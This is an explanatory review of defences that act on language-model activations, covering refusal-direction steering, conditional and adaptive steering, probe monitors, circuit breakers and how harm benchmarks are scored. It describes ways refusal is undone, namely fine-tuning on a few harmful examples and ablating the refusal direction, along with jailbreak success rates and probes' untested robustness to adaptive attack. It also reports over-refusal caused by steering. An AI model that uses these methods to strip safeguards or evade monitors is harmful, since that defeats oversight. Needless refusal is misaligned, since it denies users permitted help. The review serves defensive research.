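# Defences that act on a language model's internal activations, and how well they cover different kinds of harm

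## Refusal, internal activations and harm categories

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or a phishing campaign. But people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs or settings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Many safeguards therefore check the text that goes into the model or comes out of it. Another group of defences works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a request into an answer.

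Researchers build these defences from examples of harmful requests, and every collection of examples omits some kinds of harm. A developer who has built a defence from requests about weapons and hacking needs to know whether it also works against fraud, misinformation or psychological abuse. This depends partly on how models represent harm internally and partly on how researchers categorise harms and count successes.

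### Activations and directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ in two steps:

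$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then processes each token's list separately. Both steps add to the running list without overwriting it, and researchers call this list the residual stream. Here, an activation is the list for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

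A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Its direction is where the arrow points, whatever its length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1, 2)$, the products sum to 8 and each arrow has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. The arrow $(2, 4, 4)$ is twice as long as $a$ but has a cosine of 1 with it, because it points the same way. The arrow $(2, -2, 1)$ is at right angles to $a$ and has a cosine of 0 with it. Opposite arrows have a cosine of −1.

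Examples with only a few dimensions give a misleading sense of how large a cosine chance can produce. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though the two directions are still about 73 degrees apart.

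Difference-in-means is a simple way to find the direction that goes with some property, by subtracting one average activation from another. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations $(5, 2)$ and $(7, 4)$, and two harmless ones give $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$. The averages are $(6, 3)$ and $(2, 3)$, and their difference is $(4, 0)$. In this toy example, only the first number separates harmful from harmless. Adding the difference to the harmless activation $(1, 2)$ gives $(5, 2)$, the activation from the first harmful request. Changing activations in this way while a model runs is called steering.

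### Refusal training and why it is brittle

Developers teach a model to refuse after its main training, by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this often leaves the model with a refusal mechanism that identifies a request as harmful and then declines it.

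A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The share of its responses to harmful test requests that received the worst possible harm score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty. Ordinary fine-tuning data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less. The researchers concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes" to the models.

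Arditi and colleagues' work suggests what such a surface-level change might look like in a model's activations. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused.

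Harmful and harmless requests differ both in how harmful they are and in how often the model refuses them. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's cannot separate these two differences. A refusal direction tracks whether the model refuses, and it need not be the same as a harm direction, which tracks the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. Arditi and colleagues therefore computed a candidate vector for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else. Their 128 harmful training instructions came from four mixed collections. If fraud requests and weapons requests moved the activations in somewhat different directions, the average would fall between them, so finding a single direction that works does not show that the model represents all harms in the same way.

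In these experiments, the attacker can alter the model's weights or activations, whereas most users can only type prompts. The evidence on attacks made through prompts is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found that no attack or defence was uniformly effective. They also found that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Defences that act on activations fall into three groups. Steering defences push activations toward refusal while the model runs. Retraining defences change the model's weights so that harmful processing breaks down. Monitoring defences use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, and stop the answer when the probe detects harm.

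### How studies measure a defence

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, usually under attack, that get a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), y\big)$$

The attack $g$ produces $N$ inputs $x_i$ meant to bring about the harmful behaviour $y$, and the model $f$ answers each with up to $T$ tokens. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate, which a defence should lower, is the share of answers scored 1. If 30 of 200 answers score 1, the rate is 15%.

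Some studies report the defence success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a safe response. This rate and the attack success rate add up to 100% only if the judge classifies every answer as either harmful or safe. "Safe" can also mean different things. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and scored safety by using the classifier Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content. A defence that makes the model produce nonsense would score low on refusal but high on safety.

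Nearly all of these numbers rest on an automatic judge. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on three kinds of answer that are hard to classify: an initial refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many judges from earlier work failed. With judges that only search for phrases, changing the permitted answer length could alone shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained their own classifier. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) rates that classifier's agreement with human judgements as comparable to GPT-4's. Qi and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request and the answer, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Their headline rate counts only answers that score 5, so it leaves out those that score 4, which are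 still quite harmful. Percentages from the two kinds of judge are therefore not interchangeable.

A defence that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so studies also measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, as in the yoga example. For a monitor, the equivalent measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that check text for harmful content or jailbreaks. One commercial jailbreak detector caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreak prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false-positive rate of 1% will raise about ten false alarms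 for every harmful request it catches.

Detection and false-positive rates both depend on which scores or verdicts the developer counts as harmful. One filter in *BELLS-O* has a middle verdict, "Controversial". It detected 94.9% of harmful requests when the researchers counted that verdict as harmful and 82.3% when they did not. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If three harmful inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

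The AUROC can overstate how well a probe detects a new kind of harm. Suppose a developer sets the alarm threshold at 0.7, which suits weapons requests, but every fraud request scores 0.5 and every harmless request scores 0.1. The AUROC on fraud is a perfect 1.0, but the monitor catches no fraud.

### How benchmarks sort harms

A harm category is a class of harmful request in a benchmark's taxonomy. Mazeika and colleagues started from a summary of four companies' acceptable use policies and wrote 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories. One category is copyright violations, and the other six are chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, misinformation, and general harm. Qi and colleagues based their benchmark, HEx-PHI, on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. It has 11 categories of 30 requests each.

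*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses fourteen harm categories that draw on earlier research about harmful model output. Crowdworkers labelled each question together with its answer, so a harmful question with a responsible answer counts as safe. HarmBench contains only behaviours that a model should not carry out. Waibl and colleagues use eleven categories. Some cover three risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They took the rest from existing taxonomies.

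The same harm lands in different places:

| Harm | HarmBench | BeaverTails | BELLS-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs | Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance (nearest fit) | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) |
| Hacking | Cybercrime & Unauthorized Intrusion | Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft | Cyber |
| Fraud and scams | No category of its own | Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft | Harmful Manipulation |
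| Misinformation | Misinformation & Disinformation | Only about ethics, laws and safety | Harmful Manipulation |
| Psychological manipulation | No category of its own | No category of its own | Harmful Manipulation |
| Self-harm | No category of its own | Self-Harm | Self-Harm |

The category names do not fully describe what each category covers. BeaverTails counts fraud as a financial crime, but puts lying and cheating that break no law under "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", together with bullying. Its instructions to annotators list money laundering under both financial crime and organised crime. The misinformation category is narrower than its name suggests, because it excludes errors that do not concern safety, law or morality. For example, annotators were instructed to mark as safe a response that described 6 January 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election. Psychological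 harm is even harder to isolate in BeaverTails-V, a later dataset with images, because it shares a category with physical harm. *SGM* (2025) lists this category as "Physical and Psychological Harm", and its score cannot be used to tell whether a defence works against violence or against emotional cruelty.

### What "generalises" can mean

Whether a defence generalises across harm categories depends partly on how the categories are defined. Suppose a developer builds a defence on fraud requests and finds that it also stops misinformation. Fraud and misinformation are separate categories in BeaverTails, so the defence would count as generalising to a new category, but it would not in BELLS-O, where both belong to Harmful Manipulation.

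Overlap between categories adds to the problem. Ji and colleagues allowed several labels per pair and found a correlation of 0.408 between their categories for discrimination and hate speech. If a defence is trained on one category and tested on the other, the training and test data probably share much of the same material. Researchers can also redraw category boundaries for a particular study. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) treats non-violent unethical behaviour as the familiar data and merges discrimination with hate speech into one unfamiliar set. This removes the overlap between discrimination and hate speech, but bullying and harassment remain in the familiar data.

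Even when the harm categories are settled, "this defence generalises" can mean three things. One is that the defence transfers, meaning it works on a category that its developers did not use to build it. A held-out category test checks this. In *EVA*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) edited a model's weights to make it refuse harmful requests from one of the six HarmBench categories, then measured the attack success rate on each of the six. They repeated this for every category, which gives a six-by-six grid whose off-diagonal cells are the held-out tests. They also report the unedited model's rate beside each result. Readers need this baseline because a low rate means little if the model already refused almost everything in that category. HarmBench's division into validation and test sets is a weaker check, because developers may not tune on the test behaviours but may still train on some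 cybercrime requests and test on others.

A held-out category is usually new only to the defence, because the underlying model has normally had refusal training on many harms, perhaps including the held-out one. A steering defence that transfers from cybercrime to harassment may only be strengthening a refusal that the developers trained for both. This transfer is still useful to a company deploying the model, but it is poor evidence that the defence would work on a harm the original training missed.

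A defence can transfer to every harm category and still be much weaker in some, so a claim of equal strength is harder to support. The text filters that Waibl and colleagues tested detected, on average, 90.5% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 74.4% of those in Harmful Manipulation and 65.7% of those about academic dishonesty, plagiarism and similar matters. One OpenAI moderation model detected 88% of requests in the weapons category and 38% in Harmful Manipulation. These systems classify text rather than activations, so the figures show only how large a gap between categories an overall average can hide. Small samples also limit such comparisons. The margin of error for a single system is about nine percentage points either way with 100 requests per category, as in BELLS-O, and can reach about 17 with 30 per category, as in HEx-PHI.

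The broadest claim is that a defence covers harms that no taxonomy lists. No benchmark can test this directly, because adding a harm to a benchmark gives it a category. Success on many held-out categories makes the claim more plausible, but researchers had already thought of those categories. Ji and colleagues found a warning example in OpenAI's 2023 moderation tool, whose seven categories were all kinds of hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence. They gave it answers from two weakly safeguarded models. It flagged nothing under terrorism, privacy violation, or drugs and weapons, although human annotators, GPT-4 and their own classifier agreed that at least half of those answers were harmful. The test had only ten prompts per category, but zero flags in three categories is hard to attribute to chance.

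## Defences that act while the model runs: steering and probes

Steering defences and probes do not change the model's weights, but they require access to its internals, so they are tools for whoever runs the model.

### Adding a refusal direction

Refusal steering in its basic form comes from Arditi and colleagues, who applied difference-in-means, a technique already in use for other concepts, to refusal. They took the activations from the tokens that follow the instruction. These tokens belong to the chat format and mark the end of the user's message, so by then the model has processed the whole request. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages is:

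$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

To induce refusal, they added the selected vector to the activations at its own layer, at every token position:

$$x' = x + \lambda r$$

Arditi and colleagues added the vector at its natural length ($\lambda = 1$). Later researchers treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable strength. Too small a value has no effect, and too large a value can make the output incoherent.

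In a toy model, each activation has three numbers. Two harmless prompts give $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 0)$, and two harmful ones give $(1, 3, 4)$ and $(3, 1, 4)$. The averages are $(2, 2, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 4)$, and the refusal vector is the difference between them, $(0, 0, 4)$. The model refuses whenever the third number is above 2. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request might produce the activation $(2, 2, 1)$, so the model answers the request. Adding the vector changes the activation to $(2, 2, 5)$, and the model refuses. But adding the vector also changes the harmless $(1, 3, 0)$ to $(1, 3, 4)$, which matches a harmful prompt, so the model refuses the harmless prompt too.

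Constant steering over-refuses because it shifts activations by the same amount whatever the request. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a constant refusal vector stopped every jailbreak they tried on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but cut the model's compliance with the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, from 92.4% to 4.0%. With constant steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still answered 71.6% of those prompts, but its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. Steering can therefore make a model much less useful even when a test of over-refusal shows only moderate damage.

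### Adjusting the push to the request

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds the refusal vector only when the request meets a condition. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a refusal vector $v$ and a condition vector $c$ that represents a class of prompts:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big) \cdot \alpha v$$

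Here $h$ is the activation, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$. The similarity equals the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. The function $f$ returns 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the toy model, with $c = (0, 0, 1)$ and a threshold of 0.25, the jailbreak $(2, 2, 1)$ has a similarity of 1/3 and triggers steering. Both harmless activations have a similarity of 0, so steering leaves them unchanged.

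Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector by following 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, so the vector captures the difference between refusing and complying with the topic held fixed. For the condition vector, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, spread over 45 harm categories, with harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. An automatic search then chose the layer, the similarity threshold and whether steering should trigger above or below it. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. The model's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

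With CAST, a developer can also build separate condition vectors for particular categories, such as hate speech and legal opinions, and steer the model toward refusal if either condition holds. Reversing the test for a condition makes the model refuse everything except one topic. Such a rule also worked on gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, although none of these categories was used to build the vectors. It covers new harms only because it refuses anything unlike the permitted topic, so it suits a specialised assistant but would be useless in a general one.

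*C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the standard implementation of the switch checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it cannot respond to harm that emerges later in the answer. Once steering starts, it continues for the whole answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that with a strict condition, CAST often failed to start, and raising the steering strength then did little to reduce toxic output.

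Harmless prompts can also trigger a condition by mistake. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, all three of their models scored 0% on two maths benchmarks, apparently because the condition treated maths problems as malicious. Lee and colleagues could not have noticed this in their main test, because they took the harmless prompts for both building and testing CAST from Alpaca.

AdaSteer replaces the switch with a variable strength. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, compute their refusal direction from harmful prompts alone, subtracting the average activation of those the model answered from the average of those it refused. This avoids some of the mixture of harm and refusal in Arditi and colleagues' subtraction. A separate harm direction compares harmless and harmful prompts, all of which the model answered. Steering then adds two vectors with separate strengths:

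$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

The vector $v_r$ pushes toward refusal and $v_c$ toward compliance. For a range of harmful prompts that the model had answered, Zhao and colleagues recorded each prompt's position along the refusal direction, $p_r$, and the strength of push needed to make the model refuse, $\lambda_r$. The relation was almost linear, so they fitted the line $\lambda_r = w_r \, p_r + b_r$. In the toy model, the standard push moves a jailbreak at $(2, 2, -3)$ only to $(2, 2, 1)$, where it still works. A push one and a half times as strong moves it to $(2, 2, 3)$, and the model refuses.

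AdaSteer sets $\lambda_c$ in the same way, from each prompt's position along the harm direction, so requests that look safer get a stronger push toward compliance. However, it defines $v_c$ as the projection of the harm direction onto the refusal direction, so both pushes run along the same line, and it uses the harm direction only to measure the request. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AdaSteer raised the average defence success rate across seven kinds of jailbreak from 41.4% to 91.7%, while compliance with harmless prompts fell from 95.0% to 91.1%.

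AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no switch and no separate measurement of harm. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

They choose $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless activations and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. They first collect many harmless activations and find the directions in which these are close to zero. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions, which is almost nothing for a harmless prompt. They then fit a second matrix $\tilde{\Delta}$ by regularised least squares, so that $\tilde{\Delta} P h$ approximates the refusal vector on harmful prompts, and set $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$.

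In the toy model, the harmless activations use only the first two numbers, so $P$ keeps only the third. A matrix that multiplies the third number by 4 adds nothing to the harmless $(1, 3, 0)$ and adds the full $(0, 0, 4)$ to the jailbreak $(2, 2, 1)$. But the guarantee covers only harmless prompts similar to those in the collection. An unusual harmless prompt at $(2, 2, 0.6)$ would get a push of 2.4 and end at $(2, 2, 3)$, so the model would refuse it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaSteer stopped 91.9% of jailbreaks on average. The steered model complied with 91.2% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 92.4% without steering.

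Rankings of these methods are less reliable than they appear from such figures, because each method's developers set up the competing methods themselves. Two studies, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Sheng and colleagues, tested CAST on Gemma-2-9B-IT against the same role-play attack. CAST stopped 8% of the attempts in one study and 91% in the other.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) independently tested constant steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. Methods that stopped the harmful variants could still make a model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when its score on MMLU, a broad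 multiple-choice exam, barely changed. General exams contain few prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless, where steering causes these unnecessary refusals.

### One direction per category: SafeSteer and CAM-Steer

All of these methods can push toward a single refusal direction. Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, instead compute a separate vector for each harm category, as the average activation on safe text minus the average on unsafe text from that category. They take activations from the model's attention step, average them over all tokens, and add the vector at a chosen layer with a multiplier. In one version, they first discard the shorter half of the differences between individual safe and unsafe activations, on the theory that these carry little information about harm. They want the model to give a safe answer that stays on topic instead of a flat refusal.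 *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim but steers toward constructive alternatives only when an internal signal related to refusal triggers it.

On Llama-3-8B, SafeSteer removed all unsafe answers in three categories, but the loss of coherence depended on the choice of safe text. The coherence score for hate and violence fell from 2.97 to 1.87 when the safe text consisted of harmless counterparts to the harmful questions, and only from 2.95 to 2.73 when it consisted of general instructions from Alpaca. SafeSteer also requires each request's harm category to select a vector, and real requests arrive without labels.

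Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, address both this problem and requests that involve several harms at once, such as a privacy violation and financial fraud. Their method, CAM-Steer, estimates the risk in each category from the activation and blends the categories' directions according to those estimates. They built it for seven BeaverTails categories: hate, drugs, financial crime, privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

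Before deployment, the method averages the model's activations over 200 unsafe prompts from each category $k$, and over 200 safe prompts shared by all categories. Each activation comes from one layer, at the last token of the prompt. Scaling the averages to length 1 gives an unsafe prototype $u_k$ and a safe prototype $s_k$. The safety direction $d_k$ is the safe average minus the unsafe average, scaled to length 1.

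When a request arrives, the method scales its activation $h$ to length 1, giving $z$, and compares it with both prototypes:

$$m_k = z \cdot u_k - z \cdot s_k$$

Since all three vectors have length 1, the margin $m_k$ is a difference between two cosine similarities. A higher margin means that the request resembles the category's unsafe prompts more than the safe ones. Margins in different categories have different typical sizes, so a calibration step converts each into a risk score between 0 and 1:

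$$w_k = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_k - \alpha_k}{\beta_k},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The researchers set $\alpha_k$ so that 95% of held-out safe prompts have margins below it, and chose $\beta_k$ so that $\alpha_k + \beta_k$ equals the median margin of held-out unsafe prompts. The score is therefore 0 for about 95% of safe prompts and 1 for about half of the unsafe ones. If $\alpha_k$ is 0.02 and $\beta_k$ is 0.08, a margin of 0.06 gives a score of 0.5.

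The next step combines the directions. For each category, CAM-Steer removes the part of $d_k$ that lies along $z$ and rescales the rest to length 1. The result, $g_k$, is at right angles to the current activation. A weighted sum then gives the combined direction:

$$q = \sum_k w_k g_k, \qquad d = \frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert}$$

Categories with a score of 0 contribute nothing. The same scores decide how far to rotate:

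$$\theta = \Big(\max_k w_k\Big) \, \frac{\sum_k w_k \phi_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the largest rotation allowed for category $k$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the limits are 37.5 degrees for financial crime and 22.5 degrees for privacy. A request that scores 0.5 on financial crime, 1 on privacy and 0 elsewhere has a weighted average limit of 27.5 degrees. The highest score is 1, so the activation rotates by the full 27.5 degrees. If both scores were half as large, the average would stay the same but the rotation would halve to 13.75 degrees.

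Finally, with $\rho$ as the original length of the activation, the method rotates it toward the combined direction:

$$h' = \rho \, (\cos\theta \; z + \sin\theta \; d)$$

Because $z$ and $d$ are at right angles and both have length 1, the new activation also has length $\rho$. For example, rotating $(10, 0)$ by 30 degrees toward $(0, 1)$ gives about $(8.7, 5)$, which still has length 10. Adding $5 \times (0, 1)$ instead would give $(10, 5)$, which has a length of about 11.2. CAM-Steer makes this change once, at the last token of the prompt in one layer, and the model then writes its answer normally. The researchers measured no increase in response time.

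Rotation can change an activation substantially even though it keeps the length fixed. The maximum angles range from 22.5 to 45 degrees on Llama and from 120 to 150 degrees on Qwen3-8B. Beyond 90 degrees, the activation points more against its original direction than along it. The researchers chose these limits by how well they stopped harmful answers on held-out prompts, without counting refusals of harmless ones, so harmless prompts depend on low risk scores to avoid large rotations. Each category gives a positive score to about 5% of safe prompts, so with seven categories up to 35% could trigger some steering. In tests of general ability, the share was 0% on Qwen3-8B, 3.8% on Llama and 16.2% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The rotations on Gemma were mostly small, and its performance on reasoning and coding held up.

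The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Using one detector and one direction for all harms lowered the average defence success rate by 1.3 to 5.8 percentage points across the three models. Keeping the separate scores but steering only along the highest-scoring category's direction lowered it by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Separating the categories therefore helped more than blending their directions, at least on test prompts sampled one category at a time.

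Replacing the rotation with a simple addition caused a drop of up to 9.2 points. But the addition moved the activation a shorter distance than the rotation, and when the researchers matched the distances, the drop shrank to at most 2.4 points. Llama's limits meant that matching increased the distance by no more than about 8%, but this recovered nearly seven points. Distance alone can't easily explain that recovery, so it remains unclear how much the rotation itself contributes.

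CAM-Steer needs little data to cover a new category of harm. On Qwen3-8B, directions derived from 10 prompts per category worked as well as directions derived from 200. But each new category still needs its own prompts. A request involving a harm outside the seven existing categories, such as misinformation, triggers steering only if its activation happens to resemble one of the unsafe prototypes.

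### How probes read activations

Probes began as diagnostic tools for finding out what information a model's activations contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and researchers later turned them into safety monitors. The simplest is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation $x$ by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

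$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probe gives high values to activations labelled harmful and low values to the rest. In the toy model, a probe with $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = -0.5$ gives the jailbreak $(2, 2, 1)$ a probability of 0.62 and the harmless prompts 0.38. The weights form a direction, as in steering, but the probe measures activations along it without changing them.

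A linear probe can separate harmful from harmless activations only with a flat boundary. A multilayer probe is a small neural network that passes the activation through one or more intermediate layers, so its boundary can bend. This helps when features signal harm only in combination. Probes can also use a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a linear probe applied to only those features that differ most between harmful and harmless examples.

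Every token has its own activation, so a probe for a whole prompt or answer has to combine many of them. It can take the average, the maximum or just the last token. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^{\top} A\theta_v$$

Each row of $A$ is one token's activation. The learned vector $\theta_v$ gives each token a harm score, and $\theta_q$ gives it a relevance score. The softmax function turns the relevance scores into weights that sum to 1. If three tokens have harm scores of 0, 5 and 0 and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 4, whereas a plain average would be about 1.7.

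The extra flexibility of attention probes does not always help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found them consistently worse than linear probes with plain averaging in several runs. One likely reason is that an attention probe must also learn which tokens matter, which is harder when harmful examples are rare.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained six-layer probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had 12.6 million parameters, against the model's 8 billion, and ran in under a millisecond, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful inputs caught, was 99% on the WildJailbreak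 dataset, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. Separate text classifiers with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 72% and 90% on BeaverTails. The researchers used only WildJailbreak's plain requests and left out its jailbreaks, so the 99% score doesn't measure how well the probes detect jailbreaks.

### Stopping an answer part-way

A probe that scores only the prompt can block a request before the model starts writing. To stop an answer part-way, the system scores the activations of each new token during generation. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a system that halts generation and replaces the answer with a refusal message if the probe flags any token in the answer. This gives the defence many chances to catch a jailbreak that the model did not initially refuse. However, if the user sees the text as the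 model writes it, they may already have read the part before the halt.

The rule also creates many chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of triggering one, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would be halted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduces this risk by averaging the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one stray high score does not block an answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that takes an attention-weighted average within each window and then uses the highest window's score.

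### Probes compared with rerouting

Zou and colleagues compared their probes with representation rerouting, a retraining method that makes the model's activations on harmful text dissimilar to the original ones. They trained the probes on the same data as the rerouted model. They also set the probes' thresholds so that both defences had about the same over-refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct this rate was 6.2%, up from 2.2% without a defence. The attack success rates on that model were:

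| Setting | Undefended | Linear probe | Multilayer probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Automated jailbreaks without access to the model's internals | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Automated jailbreaks with access to the model's internals | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Direct changes to the model's numerical input | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
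| Average | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did best in every setting on Llama. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the averages were 80.6% with no defence, 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the multilayer probe and 11.2% with rerouting. The multilayer probe beat rerouting in two of the five settings on Mistral, so the advantage of rerouting depends partly on the model.

The attackers did not know about the probes and did not optimise against them. Rerouting, however, is part of the model, so any attack that optimises against the model's weights also optimises against rerouting. The comparison therefore favours the probes, and an attacker who did optimise against them might get past them more often than these figures suggest.

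Khatri and colleagues argue that an attacker who can only type prompts cannot easily counter a probe, because the activations are hidden. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors as one layer of defence, arguing that they are often harder to bypass than text filters. However, an attacker can still see which prompts get through and adjust the next attempt, and Khatri and colleagues left tests of adversarial robustness to future work.

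Later probes locate harm more precisely. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains a probe on labels for short chunks of an AI agent's work instead of one label for the whole record. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in held-out records. It stops flagging once the model safely refuses, so a developer can use it to switch steering on and off within an answer. CAST does not allow this because it checks only the prompt, once.

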